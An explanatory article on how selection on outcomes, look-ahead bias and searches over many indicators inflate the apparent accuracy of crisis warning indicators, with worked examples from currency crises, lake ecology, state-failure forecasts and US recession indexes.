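# Selection and Look-Ahead Bias in Warning Indicators Built from Past Crises

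## How warning indicators are built from past crises

A warning indicator is a measurable quantity that people watch because they think unusual values of it come before a crisis. Analysts nearly always find such indicators by collecting past crises, looking for quantities that moved beforehand, and keeping the ones that moved most reliably. An indicator found this way usually performs better on those crises than on the next one. Part of the gap comes from selection bias, because analysts pick their cases and indicators already knowing the outcome. Part comes from look-ahead bias, which occurs when they test an indicator with information that did not exist on the date of the supposed forecast. Models of financial crises are useful for studying both biases because economists published several in the mid-1990s, before a wave of crises struck Asia in 1997.

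### Currency crises and banking crises

In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's currency in large amounts. The central bank can let the currency fall or support it by buying it with foreign currency reserves. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison (2000) therefore counts such an attack as a crisis if it leads to a sharp depreciation, a large loss of reserves, or some combination of the two. This definition includes attacks that the government defeats by spending a large amount of its reserves.

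Thailand in 1997 is the usual example. The baht had moved closely with the US dollar for years. Kaminsky (2000) recounts in *Currency and Banking Crises* that Thai export growth fell from 30 percent a year in 1994 to about zero in 1996, after a long boom in bank credit and with many lenders exposed to a collapsing property market. Speculators first attacked the currency around March 1997, and Thailand devalued in July. Within months Indonesia, Korea and Malaysia had to devalue too.

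A banking crisis is harder to date than a currency crisis. Kaminsky dates its start to a bank run that leads to the closure, merger or state takeover of one or more institutions. If there is no run, the crisis starts with the closure, merger, takeover or large-scale rescue of an important institution. By this rule, Indonesia's banking crisis began in November 1992, when Bank Summa, a large bank, collapsed and set off runs on three smaller banks. Banking and currency crises often occur together, and the banking trouble normally comes first.

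Officials want warning of either kind of crisis because the damage is large, with output falling and the trouble frequently spreading to other economies. A year or two of notice would leave time to rebuild reserves or clean up the banks. Investors are interested too. At a 2001 forum held by the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries that run short of foreign money, the economist Carmen Reinhart remarked that financial markets like early warning systems because there is always a chance of making a lot of money from them. Edison has the more modest aim of picking out the countries that deserve a closer look.

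### The signals approach

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed monitoring several indicators and treating an extreme value of any one of them as a "signal" that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. Economists call this the signals approach, and much of the later work reran, extended or criticised it. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, and Chui (2002), in *Leading indicators of balance-of-payments crises*, both lay out its steps.

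It begins with a rule for deciding when a crisis happened. For each country and month the researcher computes an index of pressure on the currency:

pressure = (% change in exchange rate) − (σₑ/σᵣ) × (% change in reserves)

Here the exchange rate is the price of a dollar in local money, so a rise means depreciation. The terms σₑ and σᵣ are the standard deviations of the two changes, which measure how widely each usually varies. Dividing one by the other keeps the more volatile series from dominating the index. A month counts as a crisis when the index exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations.

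Suppose the standard deviation of monthly changes is 2 percent for a country's exchange rate and 4 percent for its reserves, so the weight on reserves is 0.5. Suppose also that the index has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3, which puts the crisis line at 9.5. If the currency loses 8 percent in a month and reserves fall by 10 percent, the index reaches 8 + 5 = 13 and the month counts as a crisis, though neither loss alone would have made it one. If the central bank instead holds the exchange rate steady by spending a quarter of its reserves, the index reaches 12.5, which is also a crisis.

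Dating crises this way is somewhat arbitrary. Edison uses a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations instead of three because it captures more crises and agrees better with the dates in the original study. Researchers compute a separate index for months when inflation over the previous six months exceeded 150 percent, because devaluations that would be traumatic elsewhere are routine in countries with very high inflation. Under the original study's rules, 20 countries had 76 currency crises from 1970 to 1995. The same countries had 26 banking crises.

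Kaminsky and colleagues chose 15 candidate indicators, guided by economic theory and by what countries publish monthly. Several concern trade: exports, imports, the terms of trade (the price of exports relative to imports), and the real exchange rate, which adjusts the exchange rate for differences in price levels and shows whether a currency has become too expensive. Others concern the central bank's ability to defend the currency, such as its reserves and the ratio of broad money (cash plus most bank deposits) to those reserves. The rest cover credit, interest rates, bank deposits, output and share prices. Some authors count 16 because the journal version of the study added the presence of a banking crisis as an indicator of a currency crisis. The study measures most indicators as a percentage change over twelve months, which removes seasonal swings and makes countries comparable. It measures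 the real exchange rate as its distance from a long-run trend.

Each indicator then needs a threshold, the value beyond which it counts as giving a signal. The method uses the same percentile for every country rather than the same value because, as Kaminsky points out, a 30 percent fall in share prices may be an ordinary year in a small emerging market and the bursting of a bubble in a rich one. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, the indicator gives a signal in the fifth of each country's months when credit grew fastest. For exports or output, the lowest values count as signals instead.

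### Counting good and bad signals

To judge an indicator, the researcher sorts every month of every country into one of four cells. The sorting depends on the crisis window, the period after a signal in which a crisis must start for the signal to count as correct. The window here is 24 months. The invented numbers below describe one indicator over 1,000 country-months, of which 200 fell within the 24 months before a crisis.

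| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A = 60 | B = 80 |
| No signal | C = 140 | D = 720 |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the indicator gives a signal in calm months with how often it does so in pre-crisis months:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B/(B+D)] ÷ [A/(A+C)]

The indicator gave a signal in 80 of 800 calm months (10 percent) and in 60 of 200 pre-crisis months (30 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that signals are as common in calm months as before a crisis and so carry no information. Any ratio below 1 means the signals are informative.

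An official who sees a signal wants to know how likely a crisis now is. That probability is A/(A+B), or 60 out of 140, which is 43 percent. The other 57 percent of signals are false alarms, meaning that no crisis follows within the window. Although most of its signals are wrong, the indicator is still informative, because only 20 percent of all months are pre-crisis months (the base rate).

A little algebra connects the two measures. Dividing A by B gives the odds of a crisis after a signal, and those odds equal the base-rate odds divided by the noise-to-signal ratio:

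A/B = [(A+C)/(B+D)] ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

In the invented table the base-rate odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Dividing by the noise-to-signal ratio of one third gives odds of 0.75, or 60 to 80, that a crisis follows a signal. So two indicators with the same ratio can deserve very different amounts of trust if one predicts a rarer kind of crisis. Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart (2000), in *Early Warning System*, examined 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises in 25 countries. Falling share prices had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.46 for both kinds, but a currency crisis followed a signal 48 percent of the time and a banking crisis only 23 percent of the time, because banking crises were so much less common.

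The table also shows how the method picks a threshold. A lax threshold, close to normal behaviour, catches most crises but gives many false alarms, while a tight one misses all but the worst crises. The researcher tries a wide range of percentiles and keeps the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio for all the countries combined. Since the base-rate odds do not depend on the threshold, this is the same as minimising B/A.

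That criterion favors caution in issuing signals. If a tighter threshold in the invented example cut the good signals from 60 to 20 and the bad ones from 80 to 10, the ratio would improve from 0.33 to 0.125. The search would therefore choose the tighter threshold, although the indicator would then give no signal in 180 of the 200 months before a crisis. Goldstein and colleagues' figures show the same trade-off between indicators. For currency crises, the real exchange rate had by far the best ratio, 0.22, but gave a signal before only 58 percent of crises. The real interest rate had a mediocre ratio of 0.77 but gave a signal before 89 percent. Whether an official should want a low ratio depends on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm, which the ratio does not take into account.

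### From many indicators to one number

Fifteen separate indicators are hard to interpret when four give signals and eleven do not. Kaminsky compared several ways of combining them and found that the best was a sum in which each signal is weighted by the inverse of its indicator's noise-to-signal ratio. She first dropped indicators with a ratio of 1 or more, such as imports. Berg and Pattillo estimate a ratio of 0.25 for the real exchange rate and 0.78 for domestic credit relative to national income, so a signal from the first adds 4 to the sum and a signal from the second adds about 1.3.

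Researchers turn the composite into a probability by taking all past months in which it fell within a given range and calculating the share that were followed by a crisis within 24 months. In Kaminsky's sample, the probability of a currency crisis came close to 100 percent once the composite reached about 15. Chui reports that in Edison's version, which used more countries and indicators, the probability never rose above 50 percent, even when the composite exceeded 12. These probabilities are frequencies in one set of past crises, and they change if a different set is used.

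### Probit and logit regressions

The main alternative skips the individual signals and estimates the probability of a crisis directly. The researcher codes each country and period as 1 if a crisis occurs (or follows within the window) and 0 if not. She then calculates a weighted sum of the indicators, z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit regression uses P = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), so z = 0 gives a probability of 50 percent and z = −1.1 gives about 25 percent. A probit regression uses the normal distribution instead, and the results seldom differ much. Both methods choose the weights that make the observed pattern of crises and calm most probable.

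In 1996, Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose applied a probit regression to annual data on more than 100 developing countries, focusing on the kinds of foreign debt each country owed. They defined a crisis differently, as a currency depreciation of at least 25 percent that exceeded the previous year's by at least 10 percentage points, which leaves out successful defences of a currency. Because a regression weighs all the indicators together, it does not double-count two that carry the same information. It also uses how extreme each value is, whereas the signals approach records only whether the value crossed a threshold. Berg and Pattillo ran a probit on the indicators of Kaminsky and colleagues and found that it generally forecast better than the signals approach. They also found little support in the data for the idea that crossing a particular threshold matters especially. Issuing warnings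 from a probit still requires a threshold, because someone must decide whether a probability of 25 percent or 50 percent is enough to raise an alarm.

### In-sample, out-of-sample and the design date

Every figure so far, apart from the invented ones, comes from an in-sample test, which judges a method on the same crises used to build it. An out-of-sample test uses data that played no part in building the method, such as later years or countries set aside at the start. The difference matters because a researcher who tries enough variables and formulas will find some that fit. Eduardo Borensztein, who led the IMF's work on early warning models, conceded this at the 2001 forum and saw testing a model outside its sample as the only answer to the criticism.

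Holding back data is not always enough. Suppose an economist in 2000 estimates a model on data that end in 1996 and "predicts" the crises of 1997. The economist already knew what had happened in Asia, and may have included short-term foreign debt among the indicators for that reason. The date that matters is the model's design date, when its builder fixed the indicators, thresholds and formula. Berg and Pattillo accept only crises after that date as a sufficiently hard test. The signals approach has a fairly clear design date. Kaminsky's working paper *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1997) had set out the thresholds and the 24-month window by July 1, 1997, and Thailand devalued that month. The Asian crises could therefore test the approach, which did better than guesswork but not by much.

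Hindsight can enter this procedure at three points. The first is the choice of cases. Edison notes that such studies usually include a country only if it has had at least one crisis. The second is the choice of indicators, which researchers keep or drop based on how well they predicted the same crises that the finished model will then appear to predict. The third is the data used in each supposed forecast. A percentile or an average computed over 1970 to 1995 and then applied to a month in 1982 includes thirteen years of data from after 1982.

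## Studying only the cases in which a crisis came

Selection on the outcome is the practice of choosing cases for study because the event happened in them. Suppose an analyst studies twelve currency crises and finds that credit had boomed in the two years before ten of them. This does not show how likely a credit boom is to end in a crisis, because the analyst has not looked at the booms that ended without one, and there may have been a hundred of those.

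The signals approach partly avoids this selection bias by counting calm months too, but most samples contain only countries that have had a crisis.

### From "crises had signals" to "signals mean crises"

A study of past crises estimates the probability of a signal given a crisis, written P(signal | crisis). An official needs the reverse, P(crisis | signal), which is A/(A+B) in the four-cell table. Bayes' rule connects the two. The share of all periods that have both a signal and a crisis after it equals P(signal | crisis) × P(crisis). It also equals P(crisis | signal) × P(signal). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by P(signal) gives

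P(crisis | signal) = P(signal | crisis) × P(crisis) ÷ P(signal)

where P(signal) adds up the correct signals and the false alarms:

P(signal) = P(signal | crisis) × P(crisis) + P(signal | calm) × P(calm)

Suppose an indicator signals before 80 percent of crises and in 20 percent of calm periods, and that 4 percent of all periods come before a crisis (the base rate). Of 1,000 periods, 40 come before a crisis, and the indicator signals in 32 of them. It also signals in 192 of the 960 calm periods. Of the 224 signals, 32 are right, so a signal raises the probability of a crisis from 4 percent to about 14 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1 percent. An official who had heard that the indicator "gave a signal before 80 percent of past crises" would probably expect a crisis to be much more likely after a signal than it is.

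An analyst who studies only the crises sees the 32 correct signals and the 8 misses but not the 192 false alarms. The indicator's 80 percent detection rate does not depend on what happened in calm periods. If the indicator also gave a signal in 80 percent of calm periods, the probability of a crisis after a signal would be 4 percent, the same as the base rate. If it gave a signal in only 2 percent of them, the probability would be 63 percent.

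Leaving out countries that never had a crisis distorts the answer in the same direction, though less. The invented indicator in the last section gave 60 correct signals and 80 false alarms in 1,000 country-months, so 43 percent of its signals were right. If we add 1,000 months from countries with no crises, and the indicator gives a signal in 10 percent of them, the same rate as in the calm months already counted, there are 100 more false alarms. The noise-to-signal ratio does not change, but only 25 percent of the signals are now right.

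### Geddes on growth and revolutions

Political scientists have long debated the same problem, mostly in explaining events rather than forecasting them. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested several well-known arguments built on selected cases on wider samples.

Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps a poor country grow, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept unions weak. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (illegal or wholly state-run unions, or severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among those five countries there was no relationship, since all had grown fast and all scored fairly high on repression. She points out that this sample can lead to opposite mistakes.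 A case-study researcher sees a trait that all five share and calls it a cause, while a careless statistician sees that differences in repression explain none of the differences in growth and concludes that repression does not matter.

She then looked at East Asia alone, where repression did seem to go with growth and accounted for 56 percent of the variation in it. In the wider sample of developing countries, the figure fell to 7 percent and the slope was slightly negative. Nobody had explicitly picked the East Asian countries for their growth rates, but income per person in the region grew by 5.2 percent a year on average, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing the region came close to choosing on growth. Geddes does not claim to have disproved the theory. Her measure is rough, and a test with only two variables could miss a real effect.

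Her other main example is closer to a warning indicator. The sociologist Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by foreign military pressure, which was present in all three. Geddes took nine Latin American countries with the kind of landowners and villages that Skocpol's theory requires, and checked whether a revolution came within twenty years of each defeat in which a country lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory. Defeat was a correct signal in only one of eight cases, that of Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952. The revolutions in Mexico (1910) and Nicaragua (1979) came without any such defeat. This is a small and non-random set of countries, as Geddes admits, and she used a cruder measure of threat than Skocpol did.

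### Collapses that happened by chance

In these examples, studying only the crises hid the false alarms. Selection can also produce a pattern that looks like a warning in systems where no danger was building up.

The best demonstration comes from ecology, where researchers study tipping points, at which a lake, a reef or an animal population abruptly changes state. In theory, a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so two statistics should rise beforehand: the variance (how widely the measurements spread) and the autocorrelation (how closely each measurement resembles the one before it). Researchers often tried these statistics on records of past changes they already knew about. Boettiger (2012), in *prosecutors fallacy*, recalls remarking offhand to his doctoral adviser, Alan Hastings, that some of those changes might have happened by chance, and that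 selecting them might be enough to produce what look like textbook warnings.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population with a healthy stable level and a lower threshold below which it collapses. Conditions stayed constant, so no tipping point was approaching, and the population changed only through random births and deaths. In a small share of runs, it fell below the threshold by chance. They kept the 266 runs that collapsed and compared the trends in variance and autocorrelation before each collapse with those in unselected runs of the same system. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common in the collapsed runs, so an analyst who had only those 266 records would think the standard indicators worked.

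The preprint gives the total number of runs first as 20,000 and later as 1,000. The larger number is almost certainly right, because Boettiger and Hastings describe the collapses as about 1 percent of the simulations, and 266 collapses would be 1.3 percent of 20,000 runs but 27 percent of 1,000. The smaller number may be left over from an earlier stage, since Boettiger (2012), in *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, describes a trial of 1,000 runs, of which 129 collapsed. The main comparison uses the same 266 collapsed runs either way, but the total changes the base rate.

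The pattern arises from the route a population must take to collapse by chance. A population near its healthy level soon recovers from a small drop, but the pull back to that level weakens as the population approaches the threshold, and disappears there. A run that ends in collapse must therefore include a long excursion into the region where the pull is weak. During the excursion, the measurements spread out and each one stays close to the one before, so variance and autocorrelation both rise. Studying only the runs that collapsed means selecting runs that end with such an excursion.

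Boettiger and Hastings do not count this as a success, even though the statistics rose and the populations collapsed. At the time when someone would have to make the forecast, the population is still strongly pulled back toward its healthy level and will most likely return to it. Many runs drift down, show the same rise for a while and recover. Even if the rise appeared in all 266 collapsed runs and in only a tenth of the other 19,734, there would be about 1,970 false alarms alongside the 266 correct signals, and a rise would mean a 12 percent chance of collapse.

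This error is the prosecutor's fallacy named in the title. A prosecutor commits it by telling a jury that the defendant is almost certainly guilty because the defendant matches the evidence and only one innocent person in 10,000 would. In a city of a million people, about a hundred innocent people would match.

The strength of the pattern seems to depend on the model. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016) reports simulations in which large but constant random shocks pushed a system from one state to another. These simulations produced no consistent warning signals, though variance sometimes rose weakly or moderately. Chance transitions may therefore mislead an analyst less often in some systems than in the simulated populations.

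### Tests on real lakes

The obvious remedy is to also run the indicators on systems that did not collapse. In the companion paper *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings complain that researchers had mostly tested warning signals on examples already known to be approaching a transition, and so largely ignored false alarms.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) ran the fuller test in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, using plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Washington in the United States. They first identified which groups of plankton had gone through a real tipping point, which gave them 44 series of measurements that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. They also gave the indicators a best case by tuning the data processing to get as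 many correct predictions as possible in the lakes that did change.

Most of the indicators still did no better than chance. The best group, which pooled measurements from several kinds of plankton, classified about 71 percent of yearly series correctly, but the uncertainty range of 47 to 87 percent included 50 percent, the rate expected by chance. Single-species indicators computed over a moving window did worse than chance on yearly data, at 29 percent.

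The machine-learning model EWSNet is the clearest example of what a test on transitions alone would miss. On monthly data, one version correctly classified 92 percent of the series that led to a transition but only 20 percent of those that did not. At those rates it would give about 40 correct signals in the 44 transitioning series and about 194 false alarms in the other 242. Only 17 percent of its signals would be correct, barely above the 15 percent of all series that led to a transition. Another version, trained on rescaled data, made the opposite error and missed nearly all the transitions.

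These results do not settle whether the theory is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification of the lakes a best guess, and they ran EWSNet without adapting it to lakes, although its developers recommend adapting it. The theory also predicts warning signals before only one kind of abrupt change, and most of the abrupt changes in the nine lakes were of other kinds. The 2026 review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* also describes a whole-lake experiment and sediment records in which the signals did appear.

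### Choosing on the outcome and correcting for it

Some researchers select on the outcome deliberately and get valid answers. In case-control sampling, epidemiologists who study a rare disease recruit everyone who has it (the cases) and a random sample of people who do not (the controls), which spares them from following a million healthy people. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended the method for wars and other rare political events. Their data had 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in a single year, and only 1,042 of those pairs were at war. Each war carries far more information than each uneventful pair, so a researcher can collect all the wars and a small sample of the rest, and save up to 99 percent of the variable cost of gathering data.

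The catch is that the raw probabilities come out much too high. Suppose there are 5,000 country-years and 100 of them end in a government's collapse. A researcher keeps all 100 collapses and 300 of the other 4,900, about one in sixteen. Collapses now make up 25 percent of the data instead of 2 percent, and the odds of collapse are about sixteen times too high for every country, whatever its indicators. In a logit regression the weighted sum z is the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying all the odds by the same number adds a constant to z. The weights on the indicators stay right, and only the constant term β₀ needs fixing:

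corrected β₀ = estimated β₀ − ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

Here τ is the share of events in the whole population and ȳ is their share in the sample. In the example, the term to subtract is ln(49 × 1/3), or about 2.8, so a country with a reported probability of 50 percent has a true probability of about 6 percent.

Epidemiologists usually credit the correction to work published in 1979, before King and Zeng's paper, but forecasters did not always apply it. In 1994 the US government set up the State Failure Task Force, a group of academics working as consultants to the Central Intelligence Agency, to forecast civil wars, genocides and other collapses of state authority. The group used all the failures and a random sample of non-failures, and did not correct its forecasts for the sampling. King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, recalculated the forecasts. King (2005),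 in *State Failure*, gives the examples of Brazil, whose probability fell from 0.72 to 0.11 after correction, and Somalia, whose probability fell from 0.45 to 0.04. Both corrections divide the odds by roughly 20.

The error also changed the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms that the warnings implied. If a missed failure is C times as bad as a false alarm, a forecaster should issue a warning whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1/(1 + C). The Task Force used a threshold of about 0.26, which suggests that it thought a missed failure was about three times as bad. Corrected for sampling, that threshold is 0.016, which implies that a missed failure is about 60 times as bad. King and Zeng added that even 60 might seem too low to people living in the countries at risk. They praised the Task Force's data as the best available and improved its model with neural networks and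 extra variables, but the correction for sampling changed the results most.

Correcting the constant term works only if the researcher has a decent estimate of τ, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, and if the controls are a fair sample of the cases in which nothing happened. Estimating τ is easy for wars and harder for events without an agreed list. To illustrate the problem with controls, King and Zeng describe a study that compares liver cancer patients from the local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients are also people who seek care and get tested, so the study would confuse those habits with causes of cancer. A sample of countries that have all had a currency crisis has a similar flaw. Its calm months come only from crisis-prone countries, so correcting the constant term cannot show how the indicator behaves elsewhere.

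### What crisis cases are good for

Geddes still considers close studies of crises ideal for working out how an event came about and for finding plausible causes. By reading about Thailand in 1997, with its stalled exports and falling property market, an economist can get ideas that a sample of calm months would not have suggested about what might be worth measuring in other countries.

Researchers can also compare crises with one another. A study of why some currency crises reduced output more than others does not need calm periods, because its outcome varies among the crises. In *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), Collier and Mahoney complain that disputes over selection bias sometimes stall over misunderstandings about which outcome a study is trying to explain. Crises alone can also show that an indicator is poor. One that gave a signal before only two of twelve crises will probably miss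 most future ones, however few false alarms it gives in calm periods.

A sample of crises alone cannot establish how often a signal is a false alarm, however many crises it contains. With a hundred crises instead of twelve, the analyst of credit booms would know more precisely how often a boom came first, but still not how many booms ended without a crisis. King and Zeng's formula cannot correct the problem, because when every case in the sample is a crisis, ȳ equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. The analyst has to collect some calm periods as well. According to King and Zeng, two to five for each crisis are usually enough.

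## Searching many indicators against few crises

A researcher who has collected calm periods as well as crises can still end up with a useless indicator by trying too many candidates. Economists call this a specification search, in which the researcher tries many indicators, thresholds, samples or formulas and keeps the ones that fit. This usually leads to overfitting, where a model matches chance features of past cases as well as any general patterns. Berg and Pattillo thought this danger was acute for currency crises, because economists have many variables to choose from and few crises to test them on.

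### How a useless indicator passes

Take an indicator that has nothing to do with crises and gives a signal at random 20 percent of the time. A researcher checks its reading one year before each of five crises. The chance that it gives a signal before at least four of them is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.0067

The first term covers the five ways of missing exactly one crisis, and the second covers signaling before all five. An indicator that missed one would signal before 80 percent of crises and in 20 percent of calm periods. Its noise-to-signal ratio would be 0.25, the same as Berg and Pattillo's estimate for the real exchange rate, their best indicator.

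One random indicator would do this about once in 150 attempts. If a researcher tests 200 independent random indicators, an average of 200 × 0.0067, or about 1.3, will pass. The chance of finding at least one "good" indicator is 1 − (1 − 0.0067)²⁰⁰, or about 74 percent.

More data from calm periods would only confirm, correctly, that the indicator gives a signal in 20 percent of them. The mistake comes from chance matches with the five crises, so data from more crises would quickly expose it. A random indicator of this kind has roughly a one in 70 million chance of giving a signal before at least 16 of 20 independent crises, so a search through 200 candidates would almost never find one that did.

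### Trials that go uncounted

Few researchers would say they had tested 200 indicators, but every indicator has settings, and each setting a researcher tries is another chance for the indicator to fit past crises by coincidence.

The signals approach searches for the best threshold, which gives a random indicator more chances to look good. Suppose a researcher would accept an indicator that signals before four of five crises at a threshold that 20 percent of readings exceed, three of five at a threshold that 10 percent exceed, or all five at one that 40 percent exceed. A random indicator has about a 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 percent chance of meeting these standards, and a 2.1 percent chance of meeting at least one, three times its chance with the first threshold alone. With 200 random candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 74 percent using only the first threshold and almost 99 percent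 using all three.

Trying different crisis windows also adds to the number of trials. A signal 20 months before a crisis counts as correct with a 24-month window but as a false alarm with a 12-month window, so a researcher who tries both and reports the better result has made two trials.

The choice of countries may be the easiest search to overlook, because there is often a decent reason to leave one out. Suppose a researcher drops one of the five crises because the country was at war, and the indicator then has a record of four out of four. If the researcher had settled on those four crises beforehand, a random indicator would have had a 0.0016 probability of getting all four right. If the researcher could find a reason to drop any one of the five after seeing the results, the probability is 0.0067, about four times as high.

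Results change a lot with the sample. Falling share prices had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.46 for currency crises in the data of Goldstein and colleagues. When Berg and Pattillo reran the signals approach on 23 countries, the ratio was 1.59, well above 1. Only eight of the indicators were informative in their sample, against twelve in the original study. This sensitivity matters even if nobody picked countries to make an indicator look good, because it shows how much room there would be to do so.

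The definition of a crisis can also become part of the search. Wang and Zong (2020), in *Are Crises Predictable?*, criticize most studies for setting the cutoff for a crisis arbitrarily. When they compared models for Chinese currency and stock markets, they searched a range of cutoffs for the one that performed best instead of using the customary ones. This may well give more sensible crisis dates, but it also increases the number of trials.

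A researcher who reports testing 20 indicators may therefore have tried each in ten versions. The chance of a spurious success would be 74 percent if all 200 versions were independent, and 13 percent if the ten versions of each indicator were identical, which would amount to 20 trials. The actual chance is somewhere in between, because versions of the same indicator overlap.

### Why the best indicator does worse next time

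In a real search, many of the candidates have some predictive power, and the best performer probably has more than most. Its past record still overstates that power, because the indicator that ranks first in a long list has usually also benefited from chance. That benefit does not carry over to new crises, so the indicator's performance falls back toward the group average, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

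Suppose the candidates' true detection rates (the share of crises before which each gives a signal in the long run) average 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The researcher tests each on ten crises, and one of them gives a signal before eight. With so few crises, luck alone moves an observed rate by about 15 points in either direction, which is more than the candidates really differ. The best estimate of the indicator's true rate is

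average + w × (observed rate − average), where w = variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + variance from luck)

Here w is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.023), or 0.30, and the estimate is 40 + 0.30 × 40 = 52 percent. The researcher should expect signals before about five of the next ten crises, fewer than the eight in the record but more than the average candidate's four. If the 80 percent record had come from 40 crises, the estimate would be about 65 percent. Someone who saw the rate fall from 80 to 52 percent might wrongly conclude that the economy had changed.

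In *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1989) chose seven monthly series from about 55 to forecast together US economic growth over the next six months. To measure how much searching many indicators might have affected their own results, they ran the same selection procedure on made-up data and judged each result by its R², the share of the variation in growth that the forecast accounts for.

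In the first experiment, the procedure selected from 50 series of random numbers. Past growth alone had an R² of 0.163. Adding the seven "best" random series raised it to 0.228 in one run and 0.271 in the other, although the series contained no information.

The second experiment was more realistic. It used seven useful series, 28 noisy versions of them and 15 random ones. An index made of the seven useful series would have had a true R² of 0.65. Over ten runs, the indexes that the procedure chose had an average R² of 0.75 on the data used to choose them, but their true R² averaged only 0.62. So the search found useful series nearly as well as possible, but the R² on the data used for the search was 0.13 too high. Stock and Watson suspected that their experiments overstated the problem, since they had also used judgment in the real exercise.

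### Crises that arrive in waves

The arithmetic so far treats each crisis as a separate test, but currency crises cluster in time. The four Asian devaluations of 1997 followed similar booms, and the same foreign investors panicked each time, so an indicator that gave a signal before all four has not passed four independent tests. Berg and Pattillo's result for the real exchange rate looks unlikely to be luck when their 70 crises are counted separately, but that count overstates the evidence.

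The extreme case is an indicator that is the same for every country, such as the level of US interest rates. If five countries have crises in the same month, a random indicator of this kind has to be right only once to have a perfect record. The probability of this is 20 percent, so about 40 of 200 random candidates would have perfect records.

Survey statisticians have a formula for samples that come in clusters. If n crises come in waves of m each, then

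effective number of crises = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the crises in a wave are, from 0 (no more than any two crises) to 1 (identical). Seventy crises in ten waves of seven count as 70 if ρ is 0, as about 18 if ρ is 0.5, and as 10 if ρ is 1. Nobody knows the right ρ for currency crises, and it probably differs between indicators. It should be higher for share prices, which tend to fall in many countries at once, than for one country's exports. The waves may also resemble each other, which would reduce the number further.

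Counting months instead of crises makes a dataset look even larger. Seventy crises with a 24-month window give up to 1,680 pre-crisis months, but most of those months closely resemble the months next to them. Adding countries doesn't help much either if the data all come from the same episode. One well-known model used data on 20 countries to explain which suffered most in 1995, after Mexico devalued, so it was based on a single episode.

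### Stock and Watson's recession index

US recessions are a good test of these ideas because economists have hundreds of monthly economic series and only a handful of recessions. Stock and Watson built their index under the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private research organisation that dates US recessions. They began with about 280 series and cut them to about 55, mostly by checking how well each one predicted growth in a government index of current activity. They kept some poor performers because economic theory suggested they should work.

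Fifty-five series can form more than 200 million indexes of seven. Stock and Watson tested only some of these, adding one series at a time, keeping whichever scored best at each step, and repeating the process from several starting points. They also discarded some series that fitted particular episodes for no plausible economic reason. The final seven were building permits, unfilled factory orders, the dollar's exchange rate, part-time work and three measures of interest rates. One of those three was the yield spread, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds minus the rate on one-year bonds. It usually turns negative when the central bank raises short-term rates to fight inflation.

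The index looked good on past data. It was negative before each of the four recessions since 1960 and gave one false alarm, in 1967. A companion index gave the probability that the economy would be in recession six months later.

Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, describe how their model performed after they fixed it on data up to September 1988. They published its forecasts every month from May 1989, and until the spring of 1990 the typical error was about half what it had been in-sample. A recession began in July 1990. Using data through June, the model gave a probability of only 5 percent that the economy would be in recession in any month from August to the following February. In August it forecast growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent over the next six months, but by their measure of activity the economy shrank at a rate of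 7.3 percent.

The model's estimated probability of a recession six months ahead never exceeded 14 percent in 1990. It had reached 32 percent in March 1989, but there was no recession six months later. The model put the probability that the economy was already in recession at 80 percent only in November 1990, when the recession was well under way.

The problem lay in the model's seven series, not in its number of coefficients. Stock and Watson built much simpler indexes from the same series, and these failed just as badly. In the month before the recessions that began in 1973, 1980 and 1981, the yield spread was −0.61, −1.59 and −1.39 percentage points, but in July 1990 it was +0.38. Stock and Watson think that tight monetary policy had accompanied every recession since at least 1969, and that their search therefore favored series that detected it. In 1990 policy was much less tight, and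 the downturn came with falling confidence and uncertainty about a war in the Persian Gulf. If the earlier recessions are counted by cause, they may have amounted to little more than one case. The economist Christopher Sims had questioned the index's heavy reliance on interest rates when it first appeared.

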